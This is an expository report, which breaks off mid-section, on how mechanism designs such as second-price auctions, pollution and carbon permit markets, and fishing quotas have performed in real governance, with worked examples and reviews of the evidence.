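# The track record of elegant mechanism designs in real governance

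## What a mechanism promises and how to judge one in use

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for collective decisions. A mechanism, such as an auction or an election, is a set of rules that turns people's reports, votes, bids or trades into a decision or an allocation. Game theory usually starts from the rules of a game and predicts how self-interested players will behave. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls mechanism design "game theory run in reverse". The designer starts from the desired result and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to produce it, when each of them knows things the designer does not.

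The field began with work that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960 and was purely theoretical for a long time. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, dates the change to the 1990s, when economists designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs. Economists and computer scientists have also proposed mechanisms for government tasks such as limiting pollution, choosing policies, counting votes and distributing public money. Governments, political parties and online organisations have tried several of these with money or power at stake, and some writers now propose similar rules for governing artificial intelligence. Whether these mechanisms keep their attractive properties in practice is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

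### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller wants an object to go to whoever values it most, but does not know what it is worth to anyone. If the winner pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. A person who values it at $40 might bid $32 and lose to somebody who values it at $35. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a rule under which everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

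Under this rule, the person with the $40 value should bid $40. The table gives their gain or loss from three possible bids, depending on the highest competing bid.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $32 | Bid $40 (the truth) | Bid $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | wins, gains $10 | wins, gains $10 | wins, gains $10 |
| $35 | loses, $0 | wins, gains $5 | wins, gains $5 |
| $45 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 | wins, loses $5 |
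| $60 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 | loses, $0 |

In every row, the truthful bid does at least as well as any other. This holds in general because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but a rival's bid sets the price. If the bidder's value is v and the highest rival bid is p, winning is worth v − p. The bidder therefore wants to win when p is below v and lose when p is above it, and bidding exactly v achieves this whatever p turns out to be. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when each participant does best by acting on their true preferences or beliefs. The second-price auction has the strongest form of this property, because truthful bidding is best whatever the other bidders do. In weaker forms, honesty is best only given correct beliefs about the others.

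That theorem describes what people ought to do, but they often do something else. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel and colleagues gave each subject a known cash value for a virtual prize and had them bid for it 30 times. Some subjects bid under Vickrey's sealed-bid rule, and others took part in an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left. In theory the two formats are equivalent, and the price should always equal the second-highest value. It did so in 76 percent of the ascending auctions and in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones, and the difference persisted through thirty rounds of practice. Li's explanation is that a bidder in the ascending auction only has to notice, at a price of $30, that quitting yields nothing and staying in until $40 cannot hurt, while a sealed-bid bidder has to work through something like the table above mentally.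 People also misreport their preferences when the stakes are high. The medical clearinghouse is, for practical purposes, incentive compatible and tells applicants so, yet 17 percent of those who answered a survey said they had submitted a list that did not reflect their real preferences.

### What the guarantees rest on

Every guarantee in this field is a theorem that holds only under its premises, and some combinations of good properties are impossible under any reasonable premises. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), published when Hurwicz shared the economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, illustrates this with a seller, a buyer and a piano. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary mechanism without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the piano more than the seller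 does. If each person's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1,000, then under the best achievable rule they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. A designer therefore always gives up some desirable property, and it is fair to ask anyone promoting a mechanism which one.

The premises that matter most for government are less mathematical. Six recur: somebody can measure the goal, identities are real, participants do not collude, enough people take part, someone enforces the result, and outsiders cannot change the rules midway.

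In an auction, the object should go to the person who would pay the most for it, so the goal is easy to measure in money. A city deciding how to spend its budget has no such measure, so somebody has to choose a number to represent the goal. The mechanism will then optimize that number rather than the goal itself.

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain influence. The attack doesn't help a bidder in a second-price auction for a single object, because a second bid under a false name can only raise the price. But it is very effective wherever the rules count participants or reward people for recruiting others. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang et al., 2026) studies auctions of this second kind, in which buyers invite other buyers, and reports that few existing designs resist false identities and almost none resist collusion.

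Collusion defeats even Vickrey's rule. Suppose two bidders value an object at $40 and $38. If they bid honestly, the winner pays $38. If the weaker bidder agrees to bid $1, the winner pays $1 and the pair can divide the $37 saved. A better formula will not always help. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that when all participants can collude and pay one another, no reward scheme can control what they report. One person with many accounts is the extreme case, since there are no partners to disagree over dividing the money. Theorists know about collusion, but many set it aside. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) divides the work into computing the best outcome, giving individuals a reason to be truthful, and preventing people from wrecking the mechanism by acting outside it. Algorithmic mechanism design deals mainly with individual truthfulness,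 and the paper assigns collusion to policy.

Participation matters because most mechanisms get their information from the people who take part. If an auction has only one serious bidder, the second-highest bid may be close to zero. Voting systems often guard against low turnout with a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. However, a quorum also lets opponents block a proposal by not voting.

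Hurwicz's prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), was about enforcement. He argued that an equilibrium is not self-enforcing, though economists sometimes call it that because no player gains by switching strategy alone. Their claim covers only legal strategies, the moves that the rules allow, and a player who can't gain from another legal move may still gain a lot by cheating. Somebody therefore has to make cheating unattractive, and somebody has to supply the money, information and legal authority to carry out the result. Without these, he said, "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia".

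The person running a mechanism may cheat. In a second-price auction, a seller who receives a bid of $100 can claim that the runner-up bid $99, and the winner cannot check. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. They also prove that a revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it takes all bids in one sealed round, honesty is the best policy for bidders, and honesty is the best policy for the auctioneer.

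Finally, the theorems treat the rules as fixed. In government, a legislature, a court or a minister can usually change them, and participants know it. If a losing bidder can lobby to get the sale cancelled, lobbying is part of the game, and the proof that honest bidding is best no longer applies.

When a mechanism's assumptions are false, the proof no longer guarantees its results. The mechanism may still work tolerably well under conditions that no theorem covers, so its record in use is worth examining.

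### Five families

Five families of mechanism have been through enough real use to have such a record.

- Tradeable permits are rights to emit, catch or use one unit of something, and a regulator sets a cap on how many exist in a given period. Firms that can cut back cheaply sell permits to firms that cannot, so the group should meet the cap at the lowest total cost without the regulator having to learn anybody's costs.
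- A decision market is a pair of markets that price some outcome, such as the value of a company, if a proposal passes and if it fails, and the organisation takes the option with the better price. The economist Robin Hanson's proposal for a whole government on these lines, which he calls futarchy, has people vote on goals while decision markets choose the policies.
- Token voting is the usual method in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, groups in which blockchain programs and member decisions together control the treasury and the rules. Members vote with governance tokens, tradeable digital assets that carry voting power, and can often hand that power to a delegate.
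- Quadratic voting gives people a budget of credits and charges v squared credits for v votes on one question, so that strong feelings count for more but at a rising price. Quadratic funding applies a related idea to matching donations, and rewards projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones.
- In liquid democracy each member votes directly or hands the vote to another member, who may pass it on, and the original owner can take it back at any time. Its supporters hope to join the openness of a referendum to the knowledge of people who follow a subject closely.

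### Judging a mechanism in use

The same five questions apply to each case, whatever the family.

1. Was the result binding, meaning that it took effect without anyone in authority having to approve it?
2. What was at stake?
3. Compared with what was the outcome good or bad?
4. Who held an override, a power to stop, change or reverse what the mechanism decided?
5. Did it last?

A famous test of Vickrey's auction came in 1990, when the New Zealand government sold radio spectrum licences through ten simultaneous second-price auctions. The results were binding and the stakes were large. According to Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, the sale raised $36 million against a forecast of $250 million, and one firm that bid $100,000 for a licence paid $6. Roughgarden blames the simultaneous format, since Vickrey's theorem covers one object sold alone. It does not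 establish how to bid when a bidder wants one licence out of several and must guess where the competition will be weak.

The $250 million forecast is a poor standard of comparison, because nobody knows that another format would have raised that much. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, compared the prices of the country's cellular licences with those from later American auctions, which used the ascending format that specialists prefer, and found them very similar after adjusting for demographics. The comparison covers only the cellular licences, so it does not vindicate the whole sale. Revenue also does not measure whether Vickrey's rule achieved its object, which is to get each licence to the firm that values it most. A firm that values a licence at $100,000 and has no serious rival should win it, and under this rule should pay very little.

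*On the Use of Vickrey Auctions for Spectrum Allocation in Developing Countries* reports that the government went back to making winners pay their own bids from 1991 and adopted ascending auctions a few years later. The results of the second-price auctions stood, but the format did not last. It remains unclear whether it allocated the licences badly.

The case shows the difference between two claims that accounts of new mechanisms often conflate. The first is that the mechanism ran, meaning that people took part, the software or the officials counted correctly, and the result took effect. Attendance figures and transaction records can establish that. The second is that it produced better decisions than the alternative, and judging this requires some idea of what a committee, a simple majority vote or an ordinary regulation would have done in its place. Good evidence for the second claim is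 scarce. A randomised trial provides it, and a comparison with similar places or earlier years provides a weaker form. High turnout or participant satisfaction does not provide such evidence.

Who reports the case also matters. Many accounts of new mechanisms come from the people who designed, sold or campaigned for them. Education research indicates how large the effect might be, because developers and independent researchers have both evaluated the same kinds of programme. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, found that studies which developers ran or commissioned reported substantially larger benefits than independent ones, and that better programmes did not explain the difference. The Hechinger Report (2019), in *The dark side of education research*, put the gap at 70 percent. The gap need not involve fraud,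 and Wolf suggested that a developer is likely to call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

Research on democratic reforms, which are closer to the subject of this report, shows a similar pattern. Spada and Ryan (2017), in *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation*, reviewed a decade of articles in seven political science journals and found 151 empirical studies of citizens' assemblies, participatory budgets and other exercises in public deliberation. About 64 percent presented a best practice. Seven described a failure, and none of them appeared in the five leading journals. One of the two researchers coded the studies, knowing what they were looking for, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Still, the published record differs greatly from what happened in practice. On average, only half of Brazil's participatory budgets, in which residents decide part of a city's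 spending, lasted four years. Spada and Ryan attribute much of the silence about failures to money. The organisations that run these exercises depend on winning further contracts, want academics to validate their work, and increasingly ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

Abandoned trials are the hardest to find. Medicine can at least count them, because ethics boards and public registers record a trial before it starts. *Tracking the timely dissemination of clinical studies* describes a follow-up of 1,017 approved trials, a quarter of which stopped early. Of those, 55 percent went unpublished, compared with 34 percent of the completed trials. Economics does worse on reporting, even with a register. *Reporting all results efficiently* (Laitin, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) found results for only 421 of 3,845 registered experiments that had passed their end dates. A bias toward positive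 findings is not universal, though. *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research*, which covers 527 Swedish articles, found little sign of one. But a political party that tries a new voting system, or a DAO that drops one, usually has no duty to register the attempt or explain why it ended, and often the only trace is a website that is no longer updated.

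## How permit markets work and what they have achieved

A permit market is better documented than a party's abandoned voting system, because the regulator has to measure the activity it limits and record who holds each permit. Researchers can use those records to test whether the cap holds the total down and whether trading keeps the cost of meeting the cap as low as possible. The two claims need separate evidence, since a regulator can cap emissions without allowing trade.

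### The steps and a worked example

A market for a pollutant runs through six steps.

1. The regulator sets the cap for a period, say 140 tonnes, and creates one permit for each tonne.
2. It gives the permits to polluters free, auctions them, or does some of each. Free permits usually follow a plant's size or past emissions.
3. Instruments at each plant measure what it emits, preferably without a break.
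4. Plants trade. One that can cut a tonne for less than the price of a permit does better to cut and sell, and one that cannot does better to buy.
5. At the end of the period each plant surrenders a permit for every tonne it emitted, and the regulator cancels them. Many schemes let a plant bank its leftovers, which means keeping them for a later period.
6. A plant that is short of permits pays a penalty. This has to be well above the permit price, or plants would simply pay it instead of cutting or buying.

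Suppose two plants emit 100 tonnes each and the cap is 140, so together they must cut 60 tonnes. Cutting a tonne costs $10 at one plant and $50 at the other, and the regulator gives each plant 70 permits. Without trade, each plant has to cut 30 tonnes. With trade, the plant with lower costs can cut all 60 and sell the 30 permits it no longer needs. Suppose they agree on a price of $30 per permit, as in the table.

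| | Equal cuts | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap plant | cuts 30 tonnes for $300 | cuts 60 tonnes for $600, sells 30 permits for $900, ends $300 ahead |
| Expensive plant | cuts 30 tonnes for $1,500 | cuts nothing, buys 30 permits for $900 |
| Total cost of cutting | $1,800 | $600 |

Any price between $10 and $50 leaves both plants better off than equal cuts would. The price determines how they divide the $1,200 saving, but neither the price nor the initial allocation of permits changes which plant makes the cuts. If the regulator gave all 140 permits to the expensive plant, that plant would keep 100 and sell 40, and the cheap plant would still make all the cuts, at a cost of $600.

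A regulator who tried to get the same result by asking both plants for their costs would struggle, because a plant that wants a lenient limit has a reason to exaggerate them. The example assumes accurate meters, a credible penalty and very low trading costs. It also assumes a cap low enough to require cuts, since neither plant would have changed anything under a cap of 200 tonnes.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

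The first large pollution market covered sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. Congress created it in 1990 to cut annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). From 2000, a national cap of 8.95 million tons applied to about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel unit in the continental United States. Power companies received their permits free and could save unused ones for later years. Monitors measured emissions continuously, companies paid $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit, and almost all of them complied.

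Power stations emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36 percent, although they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. They reached the long-term target in 2007, and by 2010 they were down to 5.1 million tons. Schmalensee and Stavins report cost savings of at least 15 percent and perhaps as much as 90 percent. The range is wide partly because the savings depend on which regulation the market is compared with. Forcing every plant to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the flue gas, would have cost much more than setting a limit and letting each plant choose how to meet it. Trading also didn't minimize costs at first. In the first two years, the cost of cutting one more ton still differed a good deal between plants, so some plants made expensive cuts when cheaper ones were available elsewhere.

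Railway deregulation accounts for some of the fall in emissions. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana is low in sulphur and cheap to mine, but it lies far from the power stations of the Midwest. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates, and the average rate for hauling this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions from the units later covered by the programme had been falling since 1985, ten years before the market opened. In the first phase, 52 percent of the units relied mainly on switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it in, and they made 59 percent of the cuts. Scrubbers at about 10 percent of the units made another 28 percent. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railway deregulation produced about a third of the early cuts and the permit programme two-thirds.

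The cheap low-sulphur coal that the railways delivered would have lowered the cost of ordinary regulation too, so trading arguably deserves credit for a smaller saving. Schmalensee and Stavins accept this but reply that a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere might have kept companies from switching coal. Their reply is good if the alternative to trading is a scrubber rule. It is much weaker if the alternative is a simple emissions limit that lets each plant choose its own method, which is the harder test for any permit market.

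The programme's largest benefit was to people's health, which Congress had not been aiming to improve. Cutting sulphur dioxide reduced the harmful fine particles it forms, while lakes and forests recovered from acid more slowly than scientists had expected. The benefits are estimated at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and better health accounts for more than 95 percent of them. These benefits came from the cap rather than trading, since any policy that removed the same tons from the same places would have saved the same lives. The market worked for roughly a decade before court rulings and new regulations left almost nobody with a reason to trade.

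### Two reviews of carbon pricing

Governments later applied permit markets to carbon dioxide, where the evidence is more extensive but also more disputed. Governments price carbon through either a permit market or a tax on each tonne, and most reviews cover both.

The largest review is by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They screened 16,748 articles, using software to rank them by likely relevance, and kept 80 that tried to isolate the effect of a carbon price. These articles contain 483 estimates for five carbon taxes and 16 permit markets, eight of which are regional pilots in China. The team expressed every estimate as the percentage gap between actual emissions and what they would have been without the carbon price.

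The average gap across all the schemes was 10.4 percent. It was statistically significant for 17 of the schemes, where it ranged from 5 to 21 percent. The gap averaged 13.1 percent for the Chinese pilots, 7.3 percent for the European Union's permit market and 5.4 percent for British Columbia's carbon tax.

The team judged that 46 percent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, for example because the comparison group was a poor match, but excluding them barely changed the average. Correcting for publication bias had a larger effect. A small, noisy study is more likely to be published if it happens to find a large effect, so the team recalculated the results using only the roughly 30 percent of estimates with adequate statistical power, meaning at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The range fell to between 4 and 15 percent, and the average to 6.8 percent.

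Schemes with higher prices did not produce larger cuts. The Chinese pilots charged less than $8 a tonne on average and the European market about $20. The largest cut, 21 percent, came from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit market for power stations in the northeastern United States, where the price averaged $3. That market opened just as shale gas became cheap, so a study can easily attribute to the permits some of the cuts that the gas caused. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest other reasons, among them that cutting emissions is cheaper in China and that firms take even a low price as a sign that the government is serious. They also found no clear difference between taxes and permit markets.

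Three years earlier, *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 37 studies. Carbon pricing generally cut emissions by 0 to 2 percent a year, and the European market cut them by 0 to 1.5 percent. Taxes did somewhat better than permits.

Much of the disagreement is about units. Suppose a carbon price brings emissions 10 percent below where they would have been and keeps them there for ten years. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues would record a cut of 10 percent. Green would usually spread the cut over the decade and record 1 percent a year. For British Columbia, one of Green's sources gives a total cut of 5 to 15 percent between 2008 and 2015, which Green converts to a little under 2 percent a year at best. But Green does not do this consistently. Green also lists a study that found Sweden's carbon tax lowered emissions by 6.3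 percent "in an average year". That figure compares emissions with what they would have been without the tax, as Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues do in their later review, and is not a yearly rate of decline.

The figures also measure cuts against different totals. One European study in Green's review found a cut of 3.8 percent between 2008 and 2016, which Green converts to about 0.5 percent a year. The 3.8 percent is a share of all EU emissions, but the permit market covers less than half of them. As a share of the emissions it covers, the cut is about 8 percent, close to the later review's figure.

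The two reviews also cover different studies. Green's includes none on the Chinese pilots, which show some of the larger effects and are the subject of 35 of the 80 articles in the later review. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues say they cannot compare the results formally because Green did not pool the estimates or weight them by quality.

The later review has the better method for estimating how much lower emissions are than they would have been without a price, so its corrected figure of about 7 percent is the better estimate. Green compared reductions with the 45 percent cut from 2010 levels that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change says the world needs by 2030, and 7 percent is small by that standard. Few of the studies Green reviewed account for leakage, the movement of emissions to places outside the cap, so the net reduction may be even smaller.

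There is less evidence for even the corrected figure than the headline suggests. The count of 17 successful schemes uses all the estimates, although only a minority had adequate statistical power. *The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) re-examines whether the evidence supports that count and the title of the accompanying press release, *Carbon pricing works*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The 2024 review also found no study of the effect on emissions for 18 of the 38 carbon prices in force by 2015, so nobody knows whether those did as well as the ones researchers chose to study.

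### How much of Europe's fall belongs to the market

The European Union's permit market opened in 2005 and became the model for many others. By 2023 the power stations and factories it covers were emitting roughly 47 percent less than in 2005. That figure does not isolate the market's effect, though people often quote it as the market's achievement. Over the same period governments subsidised wind and solar power, fuel prices changed a great deal, and a deep recession cut industrial output.

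Newer work tries to separate these causes for electricity. Ethan Eslahi studied power stations in 24 member states from 2005 to 2020 and summarises the results in *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?*, published by IÉSEG, the French business school where he teaches. Every large power station in the EU is in the market, so he had no natural comparison group. Instead he predicted monthly emissions from temperature, electricity demand, wind and solar output and international fuel prices, and attributed the shortfall in actual emissions to the market. He estimated a reduction of about 15 percent over the whole period. He found no significant effect in the pilot phase of 2005 to 2007, when governments handed out too many permits. He estimated reductions of about 12 percent in 2008 to 2012 and about 19 percent in 2013 to 2020, after power companies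 lost their free permits and the cap tightened.

The method understates the market's effect if the carbon price itself discouraged demand or encouraged wind farms, because the prediction already includes those changes. If something outside the model closed coal plants, the method wrongly attributes the resulting drop in emissions to the market. The rise in the estimated effect from phase to phase is more persuasive, because it happened as the rules became stricter.

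A rough calculation suggests how much of the fall in emissions the market explains. If emissions in 2005 are set at 100, they had fallen to 53 by 2023. If the market held them 7.3 percent below where they would have been, they would have been about 57 without it, so it explains about 4 of the 47 points. If the reduction was 19 percent, as Eslahi found for power stations in the third phase, the market explains about 12. Neither estimate covers the years after 2020, when European permits became far more expensive, so the true share by 2023 may be higher. But the effect would have to be much larger than either estimate to explain most of the fall.

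### A randomised trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and a regulator tested a permit market by choosing at random which factories would trade, so they did not have to estimate what would have happened without the market, as the studies above did. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which covered 318 large coal-burning plants, most of them textile mills, in and around the city of Surat. The pollutant was particulate matter, the soot and dust in the smoke. The permit market included 162 plants, and the other 156 stayed under the existing rules, in which inspectors visit occasionally and check the concentration of dust in the chimney. At the start, about 30 percent of the plants in both groups were breaking those rules.

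The market ran for ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic. Each permit covered one kilogram. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board gave out 80 percent of the permits free, according to the size of each plant's boilers, and offered the rest at auction. Permits expired at the end of each period. The board kept the price between 5 and 100 rupees by promising to buy any number at the lower price and sell any number at the higher. The rules required every plant to pay a deposit, from which the board would deduct a fine of twice the maximum price for each kilogram emitted without a permit.

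All 318 plants had to install continuous monitors, so both groups had the same equipment. An earlier randomised trial had shown that the monitors alone did not change emissions, because Indian law did not accept their readings as grounds for a penalty. In the market, the readings determined how many permits a plant needed. If a plant stopped transmitting, the rules assigned it a deliberately high emissions figure for the gap, and the plant had to buy permits to cover it.

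Plants held enough permits in 99 percent of cases, whereas only 66 percent of the same plants had met the old concentration standard before the trial. The two rates measure different obligations, so the gap overstates the improvement somewhat. The board showed early on that it would enforce the rules. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not paid its deposit. The board closed it for two weeks and fined it 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. When the market reopened after the lockdown, the board gave extra permits to plants that had been shut but were assigned high readings because their monitors sent no data. Without that concession, 37 plants would have been in breach for the period, and compliance over the whole trial would have been 97 percent.

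Emissions were 20 to 30 percent lower in the market group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the data. This reduction may not all be due to trading, because the trial compared a tight cap with automatic fines against a standard that many plants ignored. The board had meant the cap to be about as strict as the old rules. It first set the cap at 280 tons a month, saw from the monitors that this was too generous, and lowered it in steps to 170, encouraged by the low price of permits. A regulator that enforced fixed limits equally well might have cut emissions as much.

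The cost results are better evidence about the effect of trade itself. Over the trial, plants made 8,433 bids to buy or sell permits, and each bid indicates what cutting another kilogram would cost that plant. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate the gains from trade with bids from two real plants, which they give invented names. If both had to emit no more than 1,090 kilograms in a month, the last kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees to remove and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Polyfilm would cut its emissions to 366 kilograms and Mahadev's would rise to 1,814. Total emissions would stay the same and both plants would save money. Using a model of all the plants' bids rather than their accounts, the researchers estimate that the market lowered the running costs of pollution control by 11 percent for the same total emissions. This is much smaller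 than the two-thirds saving in the earlier example with costs of $10 and $50, because real plants' costs differ less and each further cut is harder than the one before.

At a 30 percent cut in emissions, each plant would save $648 a year on pollution control, which would not cover the monitoring cost of about $5,000. The case for the market rests instead on people living longer. Greenstone and colleagues value that benefit at 25 or more times the total cost of a 30 percent cut, though the ratio varies widely with the medical estimate they use.

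The researchers helped design the market, sat on the committee that supervises it and now advise other states, so they have an interest in its success. The random assignment of plants is a strong protection against reading the results too favourably, though an independent replication would be useful. The board kept the market, added the comparison plants in September 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad a year later. The state of Maharashtra is preparing one for sulphur dioxide. A more cautious observer, quoted in the news report *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, thinks it may take years before such schemes make an appreciable difference in India.

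### Fishing quotas

Fisheries use the same mechanism to limit catch instead of emissions. The regulator sets a total catch for the year, and each owner holds a tradeable share of it. If the regulator sets only a total and closes the season once boats have landed it, crews have to race each other, often in bad weather and with more boats than the fish can support. A crew with its own share can wait for calm seas and good prices.

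Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compared 11,135 fisheries, 121 of them with tradeable quotas, between 1950 and 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of the highest on record. By 2003, fisheries with tradeable quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others.

The fisheries in that comparison were not assigned quotas at random. Countries with good fisheries science and strong enforcement, such as New Zealand and Iceland, adopted quotas early, and their fish might have fared better anyway. Catch is also an imperfect measure of how many fish remain. And because a quota system normally combines a firm limit on the total catch with the right to trade, we can't tell from the result which of them protected the fish.

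Later tests seem to support the narrower claim that secure shares end the race to fish. Essington (2010), in *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries*, found that catches and fishing pressure became steadier from year to year under catch shares, with little consistent change in the average size of fish stocks. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual shares with a similar one that had not, and found that the shares lengthened fishing seasons. Whether fish stocks recover depends mainly on how low the regulator sets the total catch and whether fishers keep to it.

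## Why some permit markets failed and how regulators repaired them

A regulator who sets a cap has to guess years ahead how much an industry will emit. Some caps have been so high that permits became worthless, and others so low that permits became unaffordable. Permit markets have also suffered from tax fraud, from credits for emission cuts that nobody made, and from a court ruling that took away the reason to trade.

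### Too many permits in Europe

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with a three-year pilot phase. Each government set its own cap, largely from companies' forecasts, because few countries had reliable records of past emissions. In April 2006 the first audited figures showed that plants had emitted about 4 percent less than their permits allowed. The price, then about €30 a tonne, more than halved within a month. Permits expired at the end of the pilot phase, so companies could not save extra ones for later, and by late 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

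From 2008 companies could bank unused permits, which kept the price above zero but let a surplus build up. The recession cut industrial output, but the number of permits stayed at the level the EU had set in advance. Companies also used about a billion credits from projects abroad in place of permits. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion permits, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen from almost €30 in mid-2008 to less than €5.

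The main repair was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 and adjusts the number of permits on sale by a published rule. Every year the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts the permits in circulation. If there are more than 833 million, it withholds up to 24 percent of the total from the next year's auctions and puts them in the reserve. If the total is only a little above 833 million, it withholds just the excess. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve. According to EcoPolitic's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* (2026), the Commission will withhold 190,494,202 permits between September 2026 and August 2027, which implies that about 1.02 billion are in circulation.

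A reserve that later returned every permit would only postpone emissions, so since 2023 the Commission has cancelled any permits the reserve holds above 400 million. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that more than 3 billion permits have been destroyed this way. They include 270 million that Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks* (2026) dates to January 2026. Under a fixed cap, when a government closes a coal plant, the plant's unused permits let somebody else emit. Cancellation removes some of those permits, so other climate policies, such as plant closures, can reduce total emissions.

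The EU also tightened the cap, which now falls by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline each year, up from 1.74 percent before 2021. The price briefly passed €100 in February 2023, partly because expensive gas made coal more attractive to power companies.

In 2026 the EU began to loosen some of these repairs. In April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits, arguing in *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market* (2026) that a larger reserve would be a better buffer. Parliament and the member states agreed in October to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits in the reserve. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* reports that Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions.

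A wider reform, which the Commission proposed in July, is still under negotiation. The annual cut in the cap, due to reach 4.4 percent in 2028, would slow to 3.7 percent in 2031 and 1.7 percent in 2036, and the share the Commission withholds for the reserve would drop from 24 to 12 percent. Graichen, Gores and colleagues project in *Out of balance* (2026) that emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap if companies gradually use the surplus and the extra permits in the proposal. Euronews reported in *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) that a leaked compromise in November contained further concessions to industry on free permits.

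### Free permits and windfall profits

Regulators have mostly started by giving permits away in proportion to past emissions, which is known as grandfathering. This wins over companies that might otherwise block the scheme, but it can also make them a great deal of money. Suppose a coal-fired power station receives a free permit to emit one tonne of CO2, which it could sell for €20. Using the permit means giving up that €20, so the company adds it to the price of its electricity. Customers pay the extra €20, and the company keeps it as profit because the permit was free. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the permit price.

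Auctions remove the windfall, and since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their permits. Manufacturers that compete with foreign firms can't raise prices so easily, and the EU still gives them free permits through benchmarking. It multiplies each plant's output by a standard emission rate, based on the most efficient tenth of plants, so a dirty plant no longer receives more permits than a clean one that makes the same amount.

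If the allocation rises with current output, however, it also rewards production. For example, a cement plant might emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, with a benchmark of 0.8 and a permit price of €50. Under a fixed allocation, an extra tonne of cement costs the plant €45 in permits. Under output-based allocation, the extra tonne also earns 0.8 permits, so the net cost is only €5. Lowering the emission rate to 0.8 would save €5 per tonne of cement under both rules, so the plant has the same incentive to cut its emission rate. But output-based allocation gives the plant little reason to make less cement and its customers little reason to use less.

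Total emissions can then grow even if every plant complies. If output rises from 100 million to 150 million tonnes, the number of permits rises from 80 million to 120 million. The EU prevents this by drawing free permits from a limited pool and reducing everyone's allocation proportionally if claims exceed it. China's national market and Canada's federal system have no such limit. *Impacts and evolution of emissions trading systems* (Ekins, Osorio and colleagues, 2024) notes that their overall caps may not be known in advance.

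### The price spike in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) shows how a surplus of permits can lead to a shortage. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, opened the market in 1994 for nitrogen and sulphur oxides. Wyman (2007), in *RECLAIM*, describes a market of 364 facilities whose cap on nitrogen oxides was to fall from 105 to 27 tons a day. Permits were valid for 12 months, and companies could not bank them.

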